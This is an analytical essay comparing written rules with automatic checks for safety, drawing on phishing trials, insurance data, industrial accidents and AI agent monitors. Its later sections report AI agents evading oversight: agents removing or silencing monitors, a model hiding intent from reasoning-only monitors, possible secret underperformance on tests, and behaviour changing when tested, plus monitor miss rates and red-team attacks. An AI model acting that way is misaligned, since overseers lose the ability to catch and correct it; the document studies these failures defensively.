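Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider. The provider randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups, and each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups saw different kinds of training page when they clicked, and the control group saw only an error message.

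Trained employees were 9.5 per cent less likely to click on a phishing email than the control group, but the absolute difference was only 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of employees clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, compared with 31 per cent for one about holiday policy. An attacker may need only one click, and after eight months 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once.

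The effect was small partly because few people did the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to click later, but they may already have been more careful. Employees who completed several non-interactive sessions were more likely to click. The provider's compulsory annual course did not seem to help either, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who were overdue.

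Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to invest in technical measures, such as physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Such a password manager works like an interlock, because it withholds the password even if the employee has been fooled. The trial found that training achieved little, but it did not test these technical measures, so it does not show how much they would help.

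HealthTech Magazine's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the same provider's email gateway blocks about half of the 30 million messages that arrive each month. Even if the gateway worked 99.9 per cent of the time, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through, so the provider continues to rely on staff to recognise some of them.

The trial was also limited to one organisation and counted clicks rather than breaches. It didn't measure whether training made staff report suspicious emails sooner, which could protect colleagues who had not yet opened them. Recognising a skilful deception is harder than following a simple rule such as "never give the agent the live password", so the result is stronger evidence against awareness training than against written procedures in general.

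### What insurers' claims can show

Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. Insurance industry data show a similar pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the trial's results.

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compares customers' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each safeguard, it divides the probability of an incident among companies without the safeguard by the probability among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the safeguard were twice as likely to have an incident.

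| Safeguard | Ratio | Companies that say they have it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces and restores secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Tool that controls administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Security team or contractor with alert thresholds and monitoring | 2.19 | 88% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |

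An automatic tool ranks first, and a monitoring team ties with a target that a company could write on a single page. This is about the closest comparison of instruments with procedures in the data, but the ranking is weak evidence.

Selection is the main problem. Only 4 per cent of companies lacked software to enforce secure settings, and a company that neglects something so common probably neglects much else. Marsh McLennan considered each safeguard separately, though it acknowledges that companies tend to have several at once. This can mislead. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, had a ratio of 0.85 when companies used it for administrators' accounts, which, taken literally, would mean that an extra login check made incidents more likely. Companies that also used it for remote access and critical data had a ratio of 1.44.

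The phishing figure is a useful test of the method. A ratio of 1.76 implies that companies that sent fake phishing emails were 43 per cent less likely to have an incident. But the trial found only 9.5 per cent fewer clicks, and Ho and colleagues cite an IBM study in which phishing accounted for just 16 per cent of breaches. If that share is roughly right for these companies, even training that prevented every phishing attack could not explain a 43 per cent difference. Most of the difference probably arises because these companies are more careful in other ways.

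A later analysis makes a better case for procedures but has the same weakness. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsals might reveal gaps that staff then fix, or well-run companies might be more likely to hold them. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) adds that many safeguards are now so common that companies differ mainly in how thoroughly they use them, for example in whether software that detects attacks runs on every laptop or only on some.

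Commercial interests also affect this research. Marsh sells insurance and advice on risk. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed studies of security measures and found that managing which systems an attacker can reach and fixing known flaws promptly were consistently the two most effective. Both were affiliated with Coalition, which sells cyber insurance. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, argues that insurers have good reason to recommend what works, because better security reduces the claims they pay. That is a fair point, but it gives insurers no reason to publish results that make their customers look badly protected.

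Insurers disagree about whether cyber losses are getting worse. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that Coalition's average claim fell by 19 per cent in 2025, which Coalition attributed partly to better security. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) describes record highs in both the frequency and the severity of claims for the same year. The two insurers have different customers, which may be enough to explain the difference. Many other insurers could not do this kind of analysis because they keep application forms and claims in separate computer systems, as a researcher complains in Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers*.

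### Approval boards in software operations

Software companies choose between procedures and automated checks whenever they change a live system. In some companies, an engineer needs permission from a senior manager or a committee outside the team. Others rely on a colleague's review and automated tests that run before the change takes effect.

DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys people who build and run software, has compared these approaches. Its 2019 report found that teams needing formal approval from outside the team delivered software more slowly. It found no evidence that these teams had a lower change failure rate, which is the share of changes that cause a fault serious enough to need a fix or a reversal. A likely reason is that a committee reading a summary of a change cannot easily spot a mistake in the code, whereas a test runs the code.

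This research relies on people's reports about their own companies and cannot establish cause and effect. A company might set up a committee because its systems are fragile, which would hide any benefit the committee had. The result also doesn't count against every procedure, because review by a colleague is a procedure too. But software changes closely resemble the actions of an AI agent with access to a database. A manager who approves that access after reading a one-paragraph request is in much the same position as the committee.

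### Value-at-risk

In finance, a precise measurement can mislead people. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks relied on *value-at-risk*, an estimate of the loss they would not expect to exceed over a given period at a given level of confidence. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk was £10 million at 99 per cent confidence, it expected to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. The figure did not indicate whether the loss on such a day would be £11 million or £1 billion.

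Value-at-risk had several of the gas detector's advantages. It was measured in money, managers could set a threshold, and staff could check the estimate by counting the days on which losses exceeded it. But banks often based the calculation on a few years of fairly calm markets, so it gave little warning of the harms that mattered most, such as a collapse in mortgage investments or the effects of every bank trying to sell at once. Incentives made this worse. Kroll and colleagues describe how new financial technology in this period gave people both a reason and a way to understate risk.

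An AI agent's average error rate has the same limitation, because it counts a mistake that loses one reservation the same as one that loses the whole database.

At Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, measurement worked. The risk department tested the bank's bond holdings and found them vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, but the bank responded by changing the core assumptions of its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues blame a culture that rejected unwelcome information. A better model would have made little difference, because people were willing to adjust the model until it gave the result they wanted. An outside body with the power to insist on the original assumptions might have done more.

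### Where the analogy holds

Kroll and colleagues argue convincingly that AI companies can learn from older industries instead of reinventing safety from scratch, because the organisational causes of past disasters are also common in technology companies. Boeing, for example, argued that a subsystem's record on a military tanker showed it would be safe on the 737 MAX. The system on the new aircraft differed in important ways, pilots were not told about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A company makes a similar mistake when it treats a model's good record in one product as proof that it will be safe in another.

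However, this argument doesn't particularly favour instruments. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating good test scores as proof of safety, and are just as critical of audits and documentation that nobody has shown to reduce harm. The lessons they want to transfer are mostly about how organisations make decisions, such as whether someone who raises a concern has the power to stop a launch.

The case for transferring results about instruments is narrower, but it seems sound for incidents that consist of a distinct, recorded action, such as a deletion, an unauthorised login, a payment above a limit or an email to an address outside an approved list. A program can count such actions exactly and block them, much as a train's brakes respond to a red signal. If every command passes through the program, it can check them all, whereas a gas detector samples the air only where it is installed.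 The program's value still depends on how often it misses a harmful action or blocks a legitimate one.

The analogy with physical industries is much weaker for discrimination, misinformation and dependence, because no measurement of them has a known link to harm. Measuring more often would not fix that. Deliberate attacks are also a poor match for industrial hazards, even when the damage is easy to observe, because attackers can change their approach. For example, if a phishing email about passwords fails, the attacker can send one about holidays.

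Monitoring tools can control some hazards only in part. A program can stop an agent from sending a customer list to an unknown address, but it may miss one customer's details in an ordinary-looking reply to another. Testers may be unable to measure how deceptive a model is, but the booking company can still block an unauthorised deletion without knowing whether the agent was scheming or confused. Monitoring a system's actions instead of its traits avoids much of the problem of construct validity. It doesn't help when the deception is itself the harm, as when a model misleads a customer about the insurance on a rental car.

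### Harms without an agreed measure

Some people conclude that harms of this kind need a procedure in which people with different interests and expertise discuss and decide what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said at the National Academies workshop that people can define and measure risk, but safety is a social agreement about how much risk to accept.

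Kasirzadeh's example is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten. The policy set out when more capable AI models would need stronger safeguards. It defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh asks what justifies these numbers and who has the authority to choose them. If there is no good answer, a company could argue for a higher threshold so that its own system falls into a lower risk category. She wants international groups that include economists, ethicists and policymakers to set such thresholds and publish their reasons.

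The same difficulty can arise in an ordinary business. Suppose the booking company uses an AI model to decide which customers must pay a deposit. Of 1,000 customers from one district, 100 will damage a car and refuse to pay, compared with 200 of 1,000 from another district. If the model identified these customers without error, only they would have to pay a deposit, but people from the second district would still pay deposits twice as often as people from the first.

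A bias test that compares the model's errors in the two districts would show no problem, but one that compares how often people have to pay would show a large disparity. More accurate measurement cannot settle which test the company should use, so someone has to decide, preferably after hearing from the customers affected. A written appeals process could also reveal unfair decisions that neither test was designed to detect.

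People who favour measurement reply that new measures can be built. Perrier points out that colour seemed purely qualitative until scientists learned to describe it using spectra. Psychologists have also developed statistical methods for studying traits they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence and personality. Perrier suggests that AI will need physical measurement for hardware and something closer to psychological testing for behaviour such as scheming. The healthcare model partly supports this view, because researchers exposed its bias by measuring how ill the patients were and comparing that with its scores.

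This reply is convincing as a long-term research aim, but it is weaker as advice for a company spending its budget this year, because Perrier outlines a programme and does not offer a finished instrument. Psychology is also a mixed precedent, since people still argue about what intelligence tests measure after more than a century of using them.

Measurement can also follow deliberation. Once the booking company has decided what it means by an unfair deposit, a program can check every decision against that standard at little cost. Most of the early spending on preventing such a harm should therefore probably go to the people who set the standard, and more of the later spending to tools that apply it.

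However, deliberation can easily become a formality. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine or the rest of the team saw it as an exercise. Neither they nor Kasirzadeh show that expert panels or public consultation reduce the number of people harmed by AI. The case for putting procedures first is strongest for diffuse harms, but it rests mainly on the weakness of the instruments there and much less on evidence that the procedures work.

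## How accurate AI evaluations and monitors need to be, and are

A program that checks every command an agent issues still has to distinguish harmful commands from legitimate ones. How accurate it needs to be depends largely on how rare the harmful ones are.

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs in a year, and 100 of these are harmful. The company's monitor has a *sensitivity* of 95 per cent, meaning it flags 95 of the 100 harmful runs. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless runs it flags, is 1 per cent, so the 999,900 harmless runs produce 9,999 false alarms. Staff therefore receive 10,094 alerts, fewer than one in 100 of which is for a harmful run.

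| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Harmful runs caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Raising the sensitivity to 99 per cent catches four more harmful runs but does not reduce the number of false alarms. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 per cent makes about half the alerts real. The rarity of the harm affects the share of alerts that are real as much as the monitor's accuracy does. If 10,000 of the million runs were harmful, the monitor in the first row would catch 9,500 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms, so about half its alerts would be real. The same monitor could therefore work well for duplicate emails, which are common, but raise mostly false alarms when used to detect data leaks, which are rare.

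A monitor can be worth having even if nearly all its alerts are false. In the first row, one alert in 106 identifies a harmful run, compared with one in 10,000 among all runs. If an employee costs £30 an hour and takes five minutes to check an alert, each check costs £2.50 and the company pays about £270 for every harmful run it finds. That is worth paying if a typical harmful run loses a database, but not if it loses one reservation. However, checking all the alerts would take 841 hours, and the calculation assumes that the employee is as careful with the ten-thousandth alert as with the first.

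### False alarms in the delivery room

Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) uses a machine to record a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour. It is meant to detect when the baby is short of oxygen in time for a caesarean or a delivery with instruments. The older method is to listen to the heartbeat at intervals with a hand-held device. Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, a 2017 review of 13 trials with more than 37,000 women, compares the two.

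| Outcome | Risk with continuous CTG, relative to listening at intervals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baby dies during or soon after labour | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 |
| Baby has seizures | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 |
| Caesarean section | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 |
| Delivery with instruments | 1.15 | 1.01 to 1.33 |

Continuous monitoring halved newborn seizures, which affect only about one baby in 500. It made no clear difference to deaths or cerebral palsy and led to many more operations. Using an earlier version of the review, *How does electronic fetal heart rate monitoring affect labor and delivery outcomes* estimates that monitoring 628 women continuously would prevent one seizure and cause 11 extra caesareans.

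The evidence is limited because most of the trials took place before 1994 and Cochrane rated only two as high quality. Deaths were rare, at about one in 300, so the trials could have missed a modest benefit. No trial compared CTG with no monitoring at all, so the results cast doubt only on measuring the baby's heart rate continuously, not on listening to the heart.

Many of the extra operations probably happened because an abnormal recording is a poor guide to which babies are in danger. *Uncertain value of electronic fetal monitoring in predicting cerebral palsy* found that certain abnormal patterns went with 2.7 times the odds of cerebral palsy, after adjustment for other risk factors. But the condition was so rare that almost every warning was false. Only 0.19 per cent of the babies with these patterns had cerebral palsy.

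The study describes this as a false-positive rate of 99.8 per cent, meaning the share of alarms that were false. In the worked example, the false-positive rate is instead the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. *Characteristics of Heart Rate Tracings in Preterm Fetus* gives a false-positive rate of close to 60 per cent for the same technology. A vendor could accurately describe the first monitor in the worked example as having a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and a critic could accurately put it at 99 per cent. Anyone buying a monitor should therefore ask how the rate was calculated.

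A normal recording is much more informative. According to *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance*, it strongly predicts that the baby has enough oxygen at that moment. An AI monitor can be useful in the same way. In the worked example, only five of the 989,906 runs it does not flag are harmful, so staff can reasonably leave those runs alone and spend their time on the flagged ones.

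### Published error rates of AI monitors

Few companies publish error rates for the monitors they use on AI agents. Anthropic has done so for Claude Code, its coding agent. Until August 2026, users on individual and team plans had to approve, by default, each command that could change something. They approved nearly all of these requests, so Anthropic built "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the riskier actions before they run and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review. A quick yes-or-no filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check then reasons about whatever the filter has flagged.

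| What Anthropic tested | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff use | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. It is hard to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

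The 17 per cent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The measured rate is three times the rate for the invented attempts, which suggests that tests on invented examples can make a monitor look more accurate than it is.

A false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent per action adds up over a long task. If an agent takes 200 actions that need review, and errors are independent, there is a 55 per cent chance that the monitor will wrongly block at least one. Anthropic designed auto mode to limit the disruption from these errors. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route, and auto mode prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each false alarm delays the work by only a few seconds, a company can tolerate many more of them than a hospital can with CTG, where a false alarm can end in surgery.

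Whether missing 17 per cent is acceptable also depends on the alternative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the researchers were measuring. At one point the researchers replaced a routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent once they had seen 50 or more requests.

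This is direct evidence that people stop reading alerts, but it probably exaggerates how careless they are, because the testers weren't risking their own projects and the research comes from Anthropic, which sells auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A low incident count with a monitor on does not show how much the monitor contributed. Anthropic commissioned tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the company's latest models without it, so most of the protection in that test came from the models.

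An outside test of auto mode appears to have found much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of the test, describes 128 scenarios built around ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old code branches. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8 per cent of the harmless ones. One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the reviewing model, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without review. But the model also missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous actions that did reach it. Another AI model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so these figures depend partly on that model's judgement of what the user had authorised. They deserve less weight than a published study, but they suggest that an error rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold for another.

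### Monitors that work after the action

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most capable model. It read the whole record of a run, including the agent's commands and written reasoning. It covered 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

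SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs over five months. It raised no alerts at the highest level of severity and about 1,000 at the moderate level, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests. That is at most one moderate alert for every 10,000 runs, few enough for a small team to read. The monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported, as well as incidents they had not reported. The behaviour it found included attempts to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed most of the problems to agents that were too eager to finish a task, and it saw no sabotage or scheming.

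These results show that the monitor detects more than employees do, which is useful to know but a low standard. Nobody knows how many harmful runs both missed. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many incidents employees reported. If they had reported ten and the monitor had flagged all ten, it could still plausibly miss up to about a quarter of similar incidents. It could miss a far larger share of incidents that employees would never notice.

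The absence of severe alerts is similarly hard to interpret, because a monitor that could not recognise scheming would also produce none. OpenAI was using its latest model to watch agents built on similar models, so the monitor may have shared their faults. The company said it also ran other monitors, including older models, over the same records. The unmonitored 0.1 per cent of traffic came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. That would be 20,000 out of 20 million runs, and there is no reason to assume they are as safe as the rest.

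A monitor that reviews an agent's actions after the agent has taken them cannot prevent the action that triggers an alert. If the agent deletes database records, they are gone before anyone reads the alert. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build their own agents on its models, describes a service with this limit. The service can stop the conversation, but stopping it "does not undo earlier actions", and a notice that OpenAI has registered a block does not confirm that the agent has stopped. For some types of connection the service only sends alerts, and for one type it provides no monitoring. OpenAI therefore advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

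A late alert can still limit the damage when harm builds up gradually. If an agent is copying customer records one at a time, an alert after the fiftieth can let staff protect the rest. An alert can also help staff find and restore what the agent changed, or remove a permission before the next run. A late alert would have helped little at PocketOS, where a single call deleted both the data and the backups.

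Checking actions before they run has drawbacks too. Each reviewed command has to wait, so the check must be fast, and it cannot consider what the agent does next. A monitor that reads the finished run can take longer and consider all the evidence. This suggests using quick checks to block the few irreversible actions, and slower monitoring to find problems that appear only over a whole run.

### Silent failure at Buncefield

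After a false alarm, staff at least know that the monitor is running. A monitor that has stopped working may look the same as one with nothing to report.

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. A gauge displayed the tank's fuel level in the control room and had three alarms set at different heights. A separate switch was supposed to sound an alarm and shut off the flow if the level rose higher still. Both the gauge and the switch failed, according to *Buncefield*, the COMAH Competent Authority's official account of the causes.

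The gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. The tank kept filling, but the display showed a constant level below all three alarm points, so none of the alarms sounded. Staff were used to relying on the alarms and did not notice. The separate switch did not work either. It needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position, but the supplier had not explained this, and the company that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering. At 5.37 a.m. petrol began to spill from the top of the tank. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after 6 a.m., injuring over 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday. Courts later ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

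*CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) counts 14 earlier faults in the gauge over three months. *The Buncefield Incident* (Howard, 2013) explains that the gauge was working whenever an engineer left, so each repair seemed to have succeeded, but it soon stuck again. Nobody identified the underlying fault.

If two safeguards each fail on one occasion in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one occasion in 10,000. But once one has failed unnoticed, the risk is back to one in 100. At Buncefield the failures were also not independent, because the same contractor maintained both instruments and the same managers tolerated temporary fixes.

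The same neglect that disabled the depot's instruments also affected its written procedures. The Competent Authority found the procedures for filling tanks inadequate and poorly followed, even though auditors had checked them. Better written rules could still have helped. A written instruction about the padlock could have kept the switch working, and a rule that staff must investigate a flat reading during a delivery would have given them more than two hours to act. The accident is therefore strong evidence against the view that instruments are more dependable than written rules.

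The booking company could use staged deletions to find its weakest step. If it ran one often, perhaps every morning, it would also learn when its monitor had stopped working.

### Faults in coding benchmarks

Evaluations can also fail without anyone noticing. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a problem in real software and has to write code that fixes it, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because many tasks in the original were unfair. Three experts examined each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

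Many faults remained after this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4 per cent of the tasks had serious faults. Some hidden tests rejected working code because they required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

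These faulty tasks alone make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task would score about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. The faulty tasks may therefore explain part of the apparent slowdown in progress.

The benchmark also overstated models' abilities, because its tasks come from public software projects that developers also use to train their models. OpenAI found that all three models it checked, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

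OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which it later audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks were also broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The automated part of the audit identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged between 15 and 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

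Subtracting the broken tasks is not enough to correct the scores, because some faults make working code fail and others let incomplete code pass. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If 30 per cent were broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks were broken ones that these models passed.

These benchmarks measure programming skill, not harm, so a faulty score can contribute to an incident only indirectly, unlike a stuck gauge. OpenAI uses measurements of its models' capabilities to help decide what safeguards they need before release. If a test understates what a model can do, the company may release it with too little protection. The audits also show that evaluations need maintenance and that checking each task can take several engineers, so a budget that covers only running the tests is too small.

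### Systems that adapt to the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised when one of its diesel cars was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the car performed until the test was over. US regulators learned of this in 2015. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the company had adapted to the way regulators measured emissions and not to the purpose of the rules. Even measuring equipment that worked perfectly would have given results that did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road.

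AI models can produce a similar error without anyone intending it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. There is now direct evidence that the most advanced models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and even what the test is for.

Suppose the booking company's agent makes a forbidden deletion in one of every 1,000 test runs. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, all the deletions come from the remaining tenth of the runs. The rate in real use would then be one in 100, ten times the rate measured in testing. The company can't make this correction because it doesn't know how often the agent recognises a test or how much that changes its behaviour.

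Monitoring a system in use avoids part of the problem, because there is no artificial test for the model to recognise. But the model may still behave differently when it is observed, and some agents removed or silenced their monitors in October 2026.

Many monitors depend on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. If an agent writes that it will delete some files to make a test pass, a monitor can flag the plan even if the command looks ordinary. *Monitorability* is the extent to which the chain of thought reveals misbehaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, reports that monitorability is lower than in earlier models.

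One set of tests measured how well models could control what appeared in their reasoning when instructed to. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. In some sabotage tests, Astra also escaped detection by monitors that read only its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model secretly underperforming on a test. That would undermine evaluations, because a low score might mean either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that it is hiding one.

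Monitors that read Astra's actions as well as its reasoning still work reliably, according to OpenAI. In another test, the model had to secretly solve a mathematical problem while doing its main task, and a monitor with access to everything always detected this. These results are reassuring about complex misbehaviour that requires a lot of written reasoning, but less so about simpler kinds. The UK AI Security Institute had limited time for its own assessment and could not finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent.

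OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to the model's greater general ability. Some outside critics suspect another cause contributed, because the decline was steeper than expected from earlier trends. If OpenAI is right, monitors that depend on written reasoning will probably become less useful as models improve, and companies that buy them will probably have to replace them.

A block on bulk deletions is much less exposed to this problem because it ignores the agent's reasoning. Anthropic designed auto mode similarly. Its reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. However, such a monitor cannot detect a bad intention that has not yet led to a suspicious action.

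### The measurement trap

Volkswagen's software and contaminated benchmarks are examples of what Issues in Science and Technology calls a *measurement trap*, in which a measure is no longer good once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in monetary policy in 1975. Teaching to the test is another example.

The essay argues that optimising for tests is a worse problem in AI than in other fields. Developers compete on benchmark scores, so they train their models to do well on them. In other fields, a person has to work out what the test rewards and change their behaviour, which takes time and often fails, whereas an AI model can adapt during training without anyone planning it. Better tests help for a while, but developers then optimise for those too. The essay concludes that every measure eventually stops working if people optimise for it hard enough, and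 that overseers should put less effort into perfecting tests and more into detecting when a test has stopped working.

This is a strong argument against relying on a few public benchmarks, but it is less persuasive as a general claim about measurement. A model can adapt to a test only if the test, or something like it, influences its training. Some measurements also track the desired outcome directly. If the booking company counts the current reservations its agent has deleted, and the count falls to zero, the company has achieved what it wanted. The trap is therefore a greater threat to evaluations of general traits, such as honesty, than to counts of specific actions during deployment.

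One remedy is to use several measures, so that a system cannot do well on all of them by adapting to one. For an AI model that selects job applicants, the essay suggests measuring whether it identifies suitable people, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it performs equally well on new kinds of applicants.

Adding a second measure helps only to the extent that it catches what the first misses. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' successes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of these, but they refused only 6. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, because the testers mostly caught commands that auto mode also caught. A second AI monitor built on the same model could overlap with the first in a similar way.

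Keeping tests secret should also make them harder to optimise for. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI developers, customers, funders and regulators, and compared public benchmarks with private ones. Secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Developers could still use their scores to infer roughly what a private test rewarded. The researchers chose many of the simulation's features by hand and present the results as hypotheses, so the findings justify caution about secret tests but don't show that they fail.

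Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks on Anthropic's auto mode and shared some of them with Anthropic, which used them to improve its monitor. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Because Anthropic could not tune the monitor to the hidden attacks, the improvement on them was probably genuine.

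Another reply is to check measurements against what happens in use, as when a car's exhaust is measured on an ordinary road. A company could compare an AI agent's error rate in tests with the rate in a random sample of real runs that people have examined carefully. If the two diverge, the company should trust the sample. But harm may be too rare to appear in the sample. With 100 harmful runs in a million, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

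Finally, overseers can retire tests that no longer work. The essay proposes that major evaluation frameworks should expire unless someone shows that they still work. Warning signs include a sudden jump in scores, very similar scores among the leading models, and higher scores without better results in use. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, but the faults in its replacement show that a newer test is not necessarily better. Retiring a test also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

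All of these remedies need written procedures as well as tools, because someone has to decide how long a test remains valid, who may see the hidden cases, and what the company will do if a field check contradicts the test. The booking company could do this on a small scale by having one employee write new staged deletions every few months and keep them from whoever adjusts the monitor.

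## What written rules and automatic checks achieve in tests on developers and AI models

The booking company could put the rule "never delete live data without permission" in a staff handbook, in the agent's prompt, in the model's training material, or in a program that checks each command before it runs. Researchers have tested rules in all four places. Nobody appears to have directly compared a written rule with an automatic check using the same agent and the same tasks, but some of the tests come fairly close. Anthropic, which sells both the models and the checks, ran most of the tests on AI models.

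### A code of ethics for developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, publishes a code of ethics intended as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short dilemmas, such as how much user data to collect. About half, chosen at random, read that their fictional employer had built its culture on the ACM code and saw a summary of the code. The others read only that the employer had strong ethical standards.

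The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. In a dilemma resembling Volkswagen's emissions software, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code said they would write software that evades a test, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

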